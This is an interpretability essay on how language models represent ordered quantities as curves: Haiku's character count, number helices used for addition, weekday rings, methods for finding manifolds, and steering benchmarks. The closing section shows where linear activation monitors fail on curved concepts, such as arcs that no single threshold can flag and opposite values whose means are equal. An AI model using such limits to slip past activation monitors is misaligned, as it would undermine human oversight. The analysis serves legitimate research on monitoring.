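A curve that bends through a few dimensions can store 150 counts better than a straight line or 150 perpendicular directions. A straight line would be the simplest option, but it would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts far enough apart to stand out from noise, and the model rescales its activations in a way that limits the benefit of length. Using a perpendicular direction for each count would take up too many dimensions, and 41 would be no closer to 42 than to 140.

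Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to its neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to all the others. In a few dimensions the similarity cannot drop to zero and stay there. To see why, put the counts around a circle and keep only a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves, with equal weight. The cosine similarity of two points an angle θ apart is then

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

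It falls from 1 to 0 at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104°, and climbs back to 0.20 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues call this overshoot "ringing", and it also appears in Haiku's averages. Geometrically, the same effect appears as ripples in the curve.

Waves of this kind describe Haiku's curve well. They explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. Part of the gap probably arises because Haiku represents small counts more finely than large ones.

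### Comparing the count with the line width

How much weight an attention head gives an earlier token depends on the inner product of a query vector computed from the current token and a key vector computed from the earlier one. In Haiku, the activation at each line break represents the width of the line it ends, on a curve like the one for the character count. The directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream.

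Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the curves for character count and line width relative to each other. After the rotation, each count has a cosine similarity close to 1 with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width.

This comparison needs at least two dimensions. Suppose count i and width k lie on a circle at angles 2πi/T and 2πk/T, where T is larger than any width. If a head rotates the count forward by e characters, the inner product is

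cos(2π(i + e − k)/T),

which peaks when e characters remain. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product i·k has no such peak.

A single boundary head would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets, and their summed output traces a curve as the number of characters remaining changes. Two principal components explain 92% of the curve's variance.

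The last step uses a linear boundary to separate the next words that fit from those that don't. This works because, near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. On real text, a classifier using this boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Attention heads also compute the character count. The output of each important head in the first layer lies almost along a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

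### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the curve by deleting the curve's subspace from an early layer. The deletion did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break. They then edited the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Editing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line. They plot both effects but don't state their sizes.

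The researchers also used their account of the attention heads to make Haiku fail. Some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, it drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted it were mostly related to code.

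### Ten features or one curve

Before finding the curve, the researchers trained probes for single quantities and made little progress, partly because they had not yet separated the character count from the line width. They then identified the right variables with the help of a dictionary of 10 million features, learned by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. For example, one feature was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

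Ten such features cover the whole range, and two or three are active for most counts. Adding the features' directions, each weighted by how active its feature is, reproduces the curve with slight kinks near each direction. The count can therefore be described by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve. A boundary head's rotation likewise corresponds to a long list of interactions between pairs of features.

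The curve gives a much shorter explanation than the features, but it requires a known variable to average over, whereas the features can be found without labels. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax". Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with similar ranges, so the division into ranges does not seem arbitrary.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" compares the count features to place cells, since each feature covers one stretch of the line. The features for characters remaining are like boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. Features for higher counts also cover wider ranges, as in the brain's representation of numbers. These parallels concern how activity varies with position and don't imply a similar circuit. Haiku computes the count from the preceding text at every token, whereas the brain's head-direction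 system can sustain its activity without input.

### The count in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best linear probe for the count (R²) | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
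| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 has more parameters than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer line breaks, so T-Tech suspects that training data matter more than size. The models that predict line breaks well have smooth, ordered curves, while GPT-2's curve is less coherent.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how much the exact shape matters in Llama 3.1 8B. The average count activations at layer 5 again looked like a helix. Deleting their top three components sharply increased errors in line breaking, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect.

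They then trained the model to bring its count activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where to break lines. The table compares this with ordinary training on line breaks. Helix fit is the share of variance in individual activations, within the three dimensions they measured, that a perfect helix explains.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average error in characters | Helix fit (R²) |
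|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained towards a perfect helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |

Training on the shape alone nearly halved the error, which is good evidence that the helix is connected to the task. But the model trained on line breaks did better with a much less perfect helix. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must come from changes outside those three dimensions.

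Other ordered quantities do not all form similar curves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket nesting depth and table column, one principal component explained over 90% of the variance among the average activations. A number's order of magnitude required four or five components and showed no clear ordering.

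The bracket result is limited because, in the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 stands apart. The main component may therefore reflect little more than whether a bracket is open. Bassi and Tomar also warn that averages can form an orderly curve even when individual activations do not lie near it.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 problems correctly.

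In GPT-J, the first principal component of the numbers rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform of the activations also showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns by modelling the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This helix has four circles sharing one straight axis, whereas an ordinary helix has only one circle, and it has nine coordinates in total. One circle has a period of 100, chosen partly because people write numbers in base ten. The weights were fitted with linear regression after the activations were reduced to 100 principal components.

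The numbers 37 and 47 occupy the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 because they have the same last digit. They differ only on the straight axis and on the circle of period 100, where they are 36° apart. GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this geometry, since over 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10.

A straight line alone would be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997 and used it to simulate addition. For sums below 100, the simulation gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

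### Testing the helix

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the correct number. They measured how far this raised the logit of the correct answer. The table gives the results for GPT-J at the best layer, including five other tasks. The principal components and the polynomial had as many parameters as the helix.

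| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula doesn't fit just any arrangement. The helix also worked on numbers left out of the fit. Separately, the researchers fitted a helix of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, and those numbers landed roughly where they belonged, with 93, for example, between 89 and 95. This is stronger evidence of a continuous scale than a curve drawn through seven weekdays, although it involves only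 whole numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition as rotation, using the clock algorithm known from small networks. To add 4 to 37, the model would rotate the circle of period 10 by four tenths of a turn and the circle of period 100 by four hundredths. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token, the multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this helix into an answer. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for a + b fit the last token's activations better than 27 principal components did.

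### What the helix leaves unexplained

The helix did worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation task, so the model's representations of numbers must have further structure that those tasks use. Three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different part of activation space. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, so they inferred the rotation from its inputs and outputs.

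Their evidence for the sum's helix was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Feucht and colleagues later found decimal circles in Llama, which provides some of the missing evidence.

Todd and colleagues also tested those circles on month arithmetic, with offsets of up to 95 months. Llama answered 36.3% of the problems correctly. Training its activations for the two inputs towards perfect circles raised accuracy to 73.3%. Training them towards evenly spaced points on a line gave 60.5%, and towards circles in random planes, 28.4%. The circular shape therefore helps, but as with line breaks, copying the improved circles into the original model barely changed its accuracy (37.3%).

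Learning to add produces circles only under some conditions. Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition and found that circles formed reliably when the answer was split into several tokens, because each token then required a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer was a single token, whether circles formed depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

### Could persistent homology have found these shapes?

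Gurnee and colleagues labelled every token with its character count, averaged the activations by label and applied PCA. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the numerical order of the inputs to look for waves in the activations, then fitted a formula. Both methods require knowing the variable in advance. None of these studies used persistent homology.

The character count lies on an open curve, so a correct barcode would show no loop. But the curve's ends may be close enough to create a false loop. T-Tech found that Llama's count curve turns through about 290° to 350° in its first two components, depending on the estimation method, so its ends nearly meet in that plane and only the other dimensions separate them.

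Persistent homology can record a false loop in a helix if its ends are too close together. For a helix of radius 1 that makes one full turn, the result depends on how far it rises along its axis. If it rises by 1, as the ideal helix used by Todd and colleagues does, the loop appears at a scale of about 1.0 and closes at about 1.8. If it rises by 2, the loop lasts only from about 1.9 to 2.0 and would be easy to dismiss.

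The near-complete turn may depend on the choice of data. Llama's curve has a fitted period of about 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines that T-Tech used. PCA tends to produce slow waves that fit whatever range it is given, so lines of 100 characters might give a period near 100. Repeating the analysis at several line widths would show whether the period comes from the model or from the chosen width.

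Numbers could produce an even more misleading barcode. With only the circles of period 10 and 100, each with a radius of 1, adding 1 to a number moves its point by 0.62, mostly around the first circle. Adding 10 also moves it by 0.62, entirely around the second. The numbers from 0 to 99 therefore form a nearly regular 10 × 10 grid on a torus. Between scales of about 0.9 and 1.9, the barcode would show two loops and a cavity, although a number is a single variable. The two angles roughly correspond to the number's last digit and its overall size.

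In a real model, the straight axis separates 0 from 99 and could break one of the loops, while the circles of period 2 and 5 distort the other. The resulting shape would depend on the relative sizes of these parts. A torus in number activations would be a real feature of their arrangement, but a researcher without labels could easily mistake it for evidence of two independent concepts.

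## Searching for further manifolds, with and without labels

To find most of the curves described so far, researchers started from a known variable, such as the character count, and averaged the activations for each value. The rings in GPT-2 are a partial exception. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions without labels but still had to look through about 500 plots to spot three circles.

Several groups have since tried to automate the search for manifolds. Methods that work without labels have found one candidate that nobody was looking for, a scale of scientific uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B, but its discoverers did not report testing whether the model uses it. Methods that need labels give firmer results, but only for concepts someone has already thought of.

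### Ring scores for SAE clusters

One can compute a barcode for every cluster of SAE directions and rank the clusters by their longest loop instead of inspecting plots. Siddharth Setlur tried this on GPT-2 in *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*. Setlur sorted the SAE's directions into 1,000 clusters, as Engels and colleagues had done, and ran a million tokens through the model. For each cluster, Setlur collected the tokens that activated it, rebuilt their activations from that cluster's directions alone, kept 20 principal components and computed the barcode.

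Two ring scores, borrowed from a search for cyclic patterns in gene activity, summarize each barcode. The diameter score compares the longest loop bar with the size of the point cloud. The ratio score uses that bar's death scale divided by its birth scale. Additional loop bars lower a cluster's scores, because the scores are meant to find a single dominant ring.

The diameter score divides bar lengths by D√d/2, where D is the largest distance between two points and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 20, a clean, densely sampled circle would score about 0.39, and the seven ideal weekdays about 0.25. The highest score among the 1,000 clusters was 0.065. Setlur also tried a second set of clusters, built by linking similar directions, and the best scored 0.12.

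The search did not recover the days, the months or the years of the 20th century. One cluster, number 426, had nominal p-values below 0.05 on both scores, and its barcode had three longer loop bars. But its directions responded mostly to the letter "E" at the start of a passage, as in "Efficacy and toler" or "EUROPEAN J". Setlur asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a common theme and got "Truncated text beginnings". The cluster closest to a calendar had one direction for the comma in dates such as "Tuesday, October 23", but its other directions included one for numbers in legal citations.

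Those p-values are much weaker evidence than they look. Setlur compared each cluster's score with scores from the same set of clusters, so a p-value below 0.05 only means that a cluster ranks in roughly the top 5%. About 50 clusters in 1,000 would pass even if none contained a ring. The published p-values are all multiples of 1/201, which suggests that each cluster was compared with 200 scores. About five clusters in 1,000 would then score higher than all 200 by chance and get a p-value of 1/201, which is the p-value of the five clusters with the highest diameter scores.

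Another problem with the ratio score is that it ignores size. Three clusters in the second set have a ratio score of exactly 2.0000 and a diameter score of 0.0000. Any loops in them are tiny compared with the cloud, and the identical, round ratio scores look more like rounding error among nearly identical points than evidence of three rings.

### Why the known rings did not appear

Setlur mainly blames the token sampling and the ready-made SAE. A million tokens may be too few, and the same tokens dominated many clusters. Setlur also searched the most strongly activating tokens for names of days and months and found no cluster devoted to either.

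If no cluster contained the weekdays, the failure happened before the persistent homology step, which had no weekday ring to detect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a barcode can find a ring in an SAE cluster. To settle that, one could run the same code on the GPT-2 weekday cluster that Engels and colleagues had already identified, as a positive control, and see whether it ranks near the top.

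A test for loops might miss that circle, because it widens with intensity into a cone, which has no hole. Dividing each point by its intensity before computing the distances could restore the loop. The number of dimensions is probably a smaller problem here than for raw activations, because a reconstruction from n dictionary directions spans at most n dimensions. The reconstruction also leaves out whatever the rest of the dictionary represents, which removes much of the noise that hides loops.

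A better baseline would also help. One option is to put random groups of SAE directions through the same steps, as Gardner and colleagues did with shuffled recordings.

### How an SAE divides up a curve

Bhalla and colleagues start instead by asking what an SAE does to a curved concept. They model each activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which allows three outcomes.

In capture, a small fixed group of directions reconstructs every point on the manifold. The group has no more directions than the dimension of the space the manifold spans, which is two for a flat ring and four for a torus in its simplest form. In shattering, each stretch of the manifold has its own direction, and hardly any two are active together. In dilution, which lies between the two, several directions are active at each point, the active set changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group can reconstruct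 the whole manifold.

They prove that an idealized decoder achieves capture if the SAE reconstructs the manifold well, some k of its directions span the manifold's k dimensions, and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). For a flat ring, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3 and any two directions must be at least about 71° apart. An SAE that spreads many directions around a ring breaks this condition.

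To see which outcome occurs, they built artificial data with known answers. They took eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, rolled sheets, helices, discs and line segments) in six versions each, and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 directions on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. Capture was best with about four active directions. Unrelated shapes shared directions when fewer were active, and the SAEs shifted towards dilution when many more were.

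The artificial data are easier than real activations in at least two ways. They contain almost no noise. The 48 shapes also need only 126 dimensions in total, so the space could hold them all without overlap, although their random orientations cause some. A language model, by contrast, represents far more concepts than it has dimensions.

In Llama 3.1 8B, none of this produced capture. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 and tested them on concepts with known labels, such as temperature, age and colour. As they added directions, the share of variance explained kept rising well past the number of dimensions each manifold needed, which indicates dilution. When tested on calendar years, most of the SAEs had learned some directions that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that encoded the decade.

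Individual directions also differed from one SAE to the next, but the SAEs gave closely matching coordinates to the points of a given manifold. The curve that a group of directions describes is therefore more dependable than a single direction, which is often an accident of training.

### Whether curves use up the dictionary

Spreading many directions along one curve could hinder the search. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether an SAE might keep refining its representation of a few common manifolds and never learn rarer concepts.

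They suppose that the i-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the SAE's error on a manifold falls as n^−β when it has n directions. A small β means that extra directions keep helping a little, however many there already are. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found by an SAE with N directions grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold with a small β, and all the others needed one direction each. An SAE with 100 million directions found 3 million concepts and used the other 97 million directions on the manifold.

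Circles are unlikely to take up many of an SAE's directions. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss stopped improving after a few dozen directions. Spherical surfaces in six to eight dimensions were the worrying case, because an SAE could use at least 10,000 directions on one.

The problem also disappeared when the points varied in intensity as well as position. The SAEs then learned about two directions per dimension, one pointing each way, because an SAE can add its directions but not subtract them. This looks like the more realistic case, since the weekday circles in GPT-2 vary in intensity.

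But a ring with only four directions, each at right angles to its neighbours, would not cluster by cosine similarity, and the weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral did. Real SAEs therefore seem to divide rings more finely than these toy examples suggest.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste directions on a large scale. They found few nearly identical directions in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which is some evidence against large-scale waste. The exceptions included many directions for single digits and letters, but in the SAE they examined, the near-duplicate of each was never active.

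### Grouping directions by when they are active

If a curve is spread over many SAE directions, a search has to group the directions that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped them by cosine similarity, which works for a finely divided ring because neighbouring directions almost coincide. It fails for a ring with fewer than six evenly spaced directions, because neighbours are then more than 60° apart and fall outside the threshold used for Mistral. Directions that jointly span a manifold can even be perpendicular.

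Bhalla and colleagues instead look at when directions are active. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 when direction i is active and −1 when it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if i and j tend to be active together, negative if each tends to exclude the other, and zero if they are unrelated once the state of every other direction is known.

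The last property is the reason for using couplings instead of plain correlations. Suppose one direction responds to low temperatures, another to high temperatures and a third to any weather report. The first two may be positively correlated simply because both are active in weather reports. In an Ising model, the third direction can account for that correlation, and the coupling between the first two can then be negative, since one becomes less active and the other more active as the temperature rises.

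The signs of the couplings also indicate how the SAE has divided a manifold. They are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. The method therefore groups directions by coupling strength, regardless of sign. On the artificial data, this recovered the groups belonging to the 48 shapes, most cleanly when the SAE used about 8 to 16 directions at once.

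For Llama, the comparison with other measures covers only nine directions, three each for colours, days and temperature, which the researchers had selected using labels. Couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, worked about as well, so the couplings may not be necessary.

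### The one new candidate

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the search without labels on one of their Llama SAEs, which has 32,768 directions and so more than 500 million pairs. They split the network of couplings into communities and looked for those whose activity varied along only a few principal components. Temperature, colour and political bias each appeared as a community. The examples they show do not include the weekdays, which they had used to compare the measures.

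The new structure orders passages by what they call epistemic uncertainty, meaning the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. No one had labelled this in advance, and a model would plausibly represent it. The scale does not wrap around, so a search for loops would probably have missed it.

The evidence for this scale is a plot and a reading of the passages along it. Bhalla and colleagues report steering along curves only for concepts they had labelled, such as temperature and age. They do not say how many communities they looked through to find this one, and anyone who reads enough ordered lists of passages will eventually see a theme in one by chance. It is also unclear whether the scale is curved in any way that matters, since a single direction might order the passages equally well. Bhalla and colleagues present the method as a source of hypotheses and describe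 grouping SAE directions after training as a workaround.

### Clusters in raw activations

Another label-free method does not use an SAE. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) sampled 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences and analyzed each layer of nine language models separately. They scaled every activation to length 1 and reduced it to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then used a clustering algorithm to pick out dense regions, each of which they count as a "concept manifold", and left the scattered points unassigned.

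The clusters held about 65% of tokens in early layers and about 40% in later ones. A language model labelled the clusters, and 53% of those in Qwen3-8B were classified as being about syntax and 40% about meaning. Some seem to reflect meaning shared across languages. In Qwen3-4B, an English sentence and its Mandarin translation shared 24.5% of their cluster membership, compared with 19.6% for mismatched sentences. In GPT-2, whose training text was mostly English, the two figures were almost equal.

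The method does not distinguish a ring from a blob. It could put the weekdays in one cluster if they lay on a continuous ring, or in seven if they formed seven tight groups. Specht and colleagues use the clusters to compare layers and models, which does not depend on the shape within a cluster, and they do not test for loops or curvature. One could not simply compute a barcode from the reduced data either, because the distances there differed greatly from those between the original activations, especially in early layers.

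Scaling every activation to the same length could be worth borrowing, because it removes differences in overall intensity, which can hide a ring. It would not turn a weekday cone into a ring in full activations, where the weekday part contributes only a little of the length, but it might in reconstructions from a single cluster of SAE directions.

### Fitting the shape to labels

With labels, the problem becomes much easier. Modell's Manifold Probe, introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, needs only a value for each example, such as a release date, and not a guess about the shape. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the value itself. The Manifold Probe looks for any smooth function f of the value z that a weighted sum of the activation x can predict, by minimizing the average of

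(f(z) − w·x − b)²

over f, w and b together. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out the trivial answer f = 0. After finding the best function, the probe looks for the next best one uncorrelated with it, and so on. Finally, it estimates the direction in which each function moves the activation. Added together, these movements trace out the manifold.

If the weekdays formed an ideal ring, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine of the angle around it, so researchers could find the circle without first proposing one.

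Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States. For release dates, the most predictable function was close to the date itself, which a linear probe would also have found. The probe also found new functions. After a change of axes, those for release dates roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and those for places separated many of the states.

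For the steering test, Modell added points from the date curve to the activation at the end of a title and counted how often the model then named a year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and fell sharply after layer 15. The effect also varied widely with the target year.

The method assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates fit this assumption poorly, since the titles and creators of songs from the 1950s differ from those of the 2010s in more than date, so part of the fitted curve may track style or genre. For a large model, the probe also needs tens of thousands of labelled examples, unless one first reduces the number of dimensions.

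### Comparing candidate shapes

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires a guess about the shape as well as labels. The user specifies how far apart any two values should be. If the guess is that calendar dates form a circle, for example, 31 December and 1 January should be very close together. The method then looks for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces those distances, and measures the remaining mismatch on held-out examples. Repeating this for a line, a circle, a set of clusters and four other shapes lets the user compare how well each one fits.

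They used short prompts about three people and a time, such as when each was born, followed by a question. Calendar dates fitted a circle best in nearly every model, and durations best fitted a line on a logarithmic scale. But when the question asked who was born in a particular season, the same dates formed separate clusters at the last token.

The mismatch rose sharply with shuffled labels, so the method does not find shapes in just any data. In Llama 3.2 3B, the mismatch for a flat surface combining an event's length and starting date was 0.11 with the right labels and 0.63 with shuffled ones.

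The method is less good at distinguishing between shapes. For cities, a sphere fit best in all three models, but in Llama 3.2 3B its mismatch was 0.10 and the runner-up's was 0.12. Tiblias and colleagues often needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate the leading shapes, and resampling can make a small difference statistically significant without adding any data.

They suggest that models may keep several valid shapes at once. A simpler possibility is that the different shapes come from the projection, which can discard any dimensions that do not fit. For example, a curve made of several waves has some projections that resemble a circle and others that resemble a line. A good fit therefore shows that a linear readout can recover a shape, but not that the activations as a whole have that shape.

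To test causality, the researchers added random noise to the date's activation in the first layer. Accuracy fell even when the noise affected only two dimensions of the fitted projection. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently uses information in the fitted subspace, though noise there would do the same damage if the dates lay on a line.

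### Does the right shape make steering better?

*MAxBench* compares ten methods by using them to steer a model. It draws random points from the shape each method recovers, moves the model's activation towards them and has another language model grade the resulting text. The grades cover whether the text mentions the concept, whether it is fluent, whether it still follows the original instruction and how many different values of the concept appear. Each grade runs from 0 to 2, and the final score is their harmonic mean.

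Only one of the ten methods, from Wurgaft and colleagues, fits a curve, and the benchmark applies it only to the days of the week. The flat subspaces in the table pass through the concept's average activation, not through the origin.

| Method, steering towards weekdays | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
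| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| SAE directions | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Best single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Steering along the curve worked clearly better than steering within a flat subspace in one of these three models, equally well in another and worse in the third. Both methods worked far better than steering along a single direction. Most of the gain therefore comes from using more than one direction, and following the curve adds little consistent improvement.

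Much of the advantage of flat subspaces comes from their position. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, random points scattered around a concept's average, with no recovered shape, scored 1.39 across all six concepts in the benchmark. The flat subspaces scored between 1.54 and 1.59, and the best single direction scored 1.04. The scattered points did much worse in the larger models, so the choice of directions matters more there.

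The weekday scores do not show that the curve between the days means anything. The benchmark samples evenly along the curve, so almost every point falls between two days, and the text gets full marks if it mentions either one. A model in which the ring acts as seven separate steps, as Gupta and colleagues found for early layers of Llama, could score as well as one with a continuous ring.

### What each method can establish

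The table compares the methods by the labels they need and the checks that their authors ran.

| Method | Labels needed | What it can reveal | Guard against false positives | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring scores (Setlur) | None | Closed loops | Rank among the other clusters | None |
| Couplings between SAE directions (Bhalla and colleagues) | None, but a person names the result | Groups that vary in few dimensions | Artificial data with known shapes | Only for labelled concepts |
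| Dense clusters (Specht and colleagues) | None, but a language model names the result | Dense regions of any shape | Cluster separation scores | None |
| Manifold Probe (Modell) | A value for each example | Smooth curves and surfaces | Prediction of unseen examples | Steering of release years |
| Comparison of shapes (Tiblias and colleagues) | A value for each example and a list of shapes | The best shape on the list | Unseen examples and random labels | Noise in the fitted subspace |
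| Curve through averages (in *MAxBench*) | Ordered values | A curve through the values | Some values withheld | Steering, graded by a language model |

The unlabelled methods have the weakest checks, even though they need the strongest, because a search through thousands of groups will find some that look orderly by accident. Testing whether calendar dates form a circle involves only one hypothesis. Rybakken and colleagues showed that an unlabelled search can work for head direction, but head direction had already been recorded on video, so they could check their result against it.

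A language model has no such film, but labels are easy to make once a search has suggested a concept. For the uncertainty scale, people or another model could rate new scientific passages for imprecision without seeing the activations, to check whether the ratings follow the order along the scale. The Manifold Probe could then show whether the scale bends or one direction is enough. Steering along the scale should make the model's descriptions of a measurement more or less tentative. Repeating the rating and steering tests on other kinds of text would show whether the scale works outside scientific writing, the only setting where it has appeared so far.

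## What a linear monitor can and cannot read from a curved concept

An activation monitor is usually a linear probe that runs while a model is in use. If the concept is curved, the probe can fail even when the activations contain the necessary information. The weekday ring is a harmless test case with geometry simple enough to work out which sets of days a single linear probe can flag.

### One direction on a ring

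Put the days on an ideal ring of radius r, with Monday at angle 0. Within the plane of the ring, a linear probe points in some direction b. If its weights have length 1, a day at angle a scores

r cos(a − b),

plus a constant that the threshold can absorb.

With r = 1 and the probe aimed at Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday both score 0.62, Monday and Friday score −0.22, and the weekend days score −0.90. The score shows how far a day is from Wednesday but not whether it comes before or after. A second probe at right angles to the first recovers this, giving −0.78 for Tuesday and 0.78 for Thursday.

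A threshold flags every day within a certain angle of b, so it can pick out any single arc. The margin for error varies by arc, and the table gives the largest margin possible for each, calculated for an ideal ring of radius 1.

| Days flagged | Lowest flagged score | Highest unflagged score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Saturday and Sunday | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Tuesday to Thursday | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.85 |

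A linear monitor can isolate a single value on a ring less easily as the number of values grows. For N values evenly spaced on a unit circle, projecting onto one value's direction separates it from its nearest neighbors by 1 − cos(2π/N), which is 0.13 for months and 0.00015 for calendar dates.

No threshold on one direction in the plane can flag Monday, Wednesday and Friday and leave out the other days. The straight line from Monday to Wednesday crosses the line from Tuesday to Thursday. The crossing point would have to score above the threshold, because it lies between two flagged days, and below it, because it lies between two unflagged ones. Of the 128 ways to label seven days, a threshold on one direction can produce only 44, which are the 42 runs of one to six consecutive days plus flagging every day or none. For Monday, Wednesday and Friday, it labels at most five of the seven days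 correctly.

### Flagged values on opposite sides

A common way to build a probe is to subtract the average unflagged activation from the average flagged one and use the result as the direction. On an ideal ring of months, this fails completely if the flagged months are January and July. They lie on opposite sides, so their average is the centre of the ring. The average of the other ten months is also the centre, so the difference is zero.

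*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that other standard ways of training a linear probe fail here too. If the classes have equal means, no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than a constant score, for any convex loss, including that of logistic regression. This is because the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Equal means give both classes the same average score, so assigning that score to every case gives a loss no higher than the probe's.

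The theorem limits which weighted sums training can find, but better ones can exist. If the task is to flag January and July, a probe aimed at January with a threshold of 0.9 flags January and misses July, so it gets 11 of the 12 months right. Flagging nothing gets ten right. Logistic regression would still settle on a constant, because July's very low score would raise the loss more than January's high score would lower it.

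*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds a similar caution about AUROC, the probability that a random flagged case scores higher than a random unflagged one. A weighted sum can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the flagged and unflagged cases have equal means. For example, the means are equal if the flagged months are January, May and September, but a probe aimed at January has an AUROC of 0.56.

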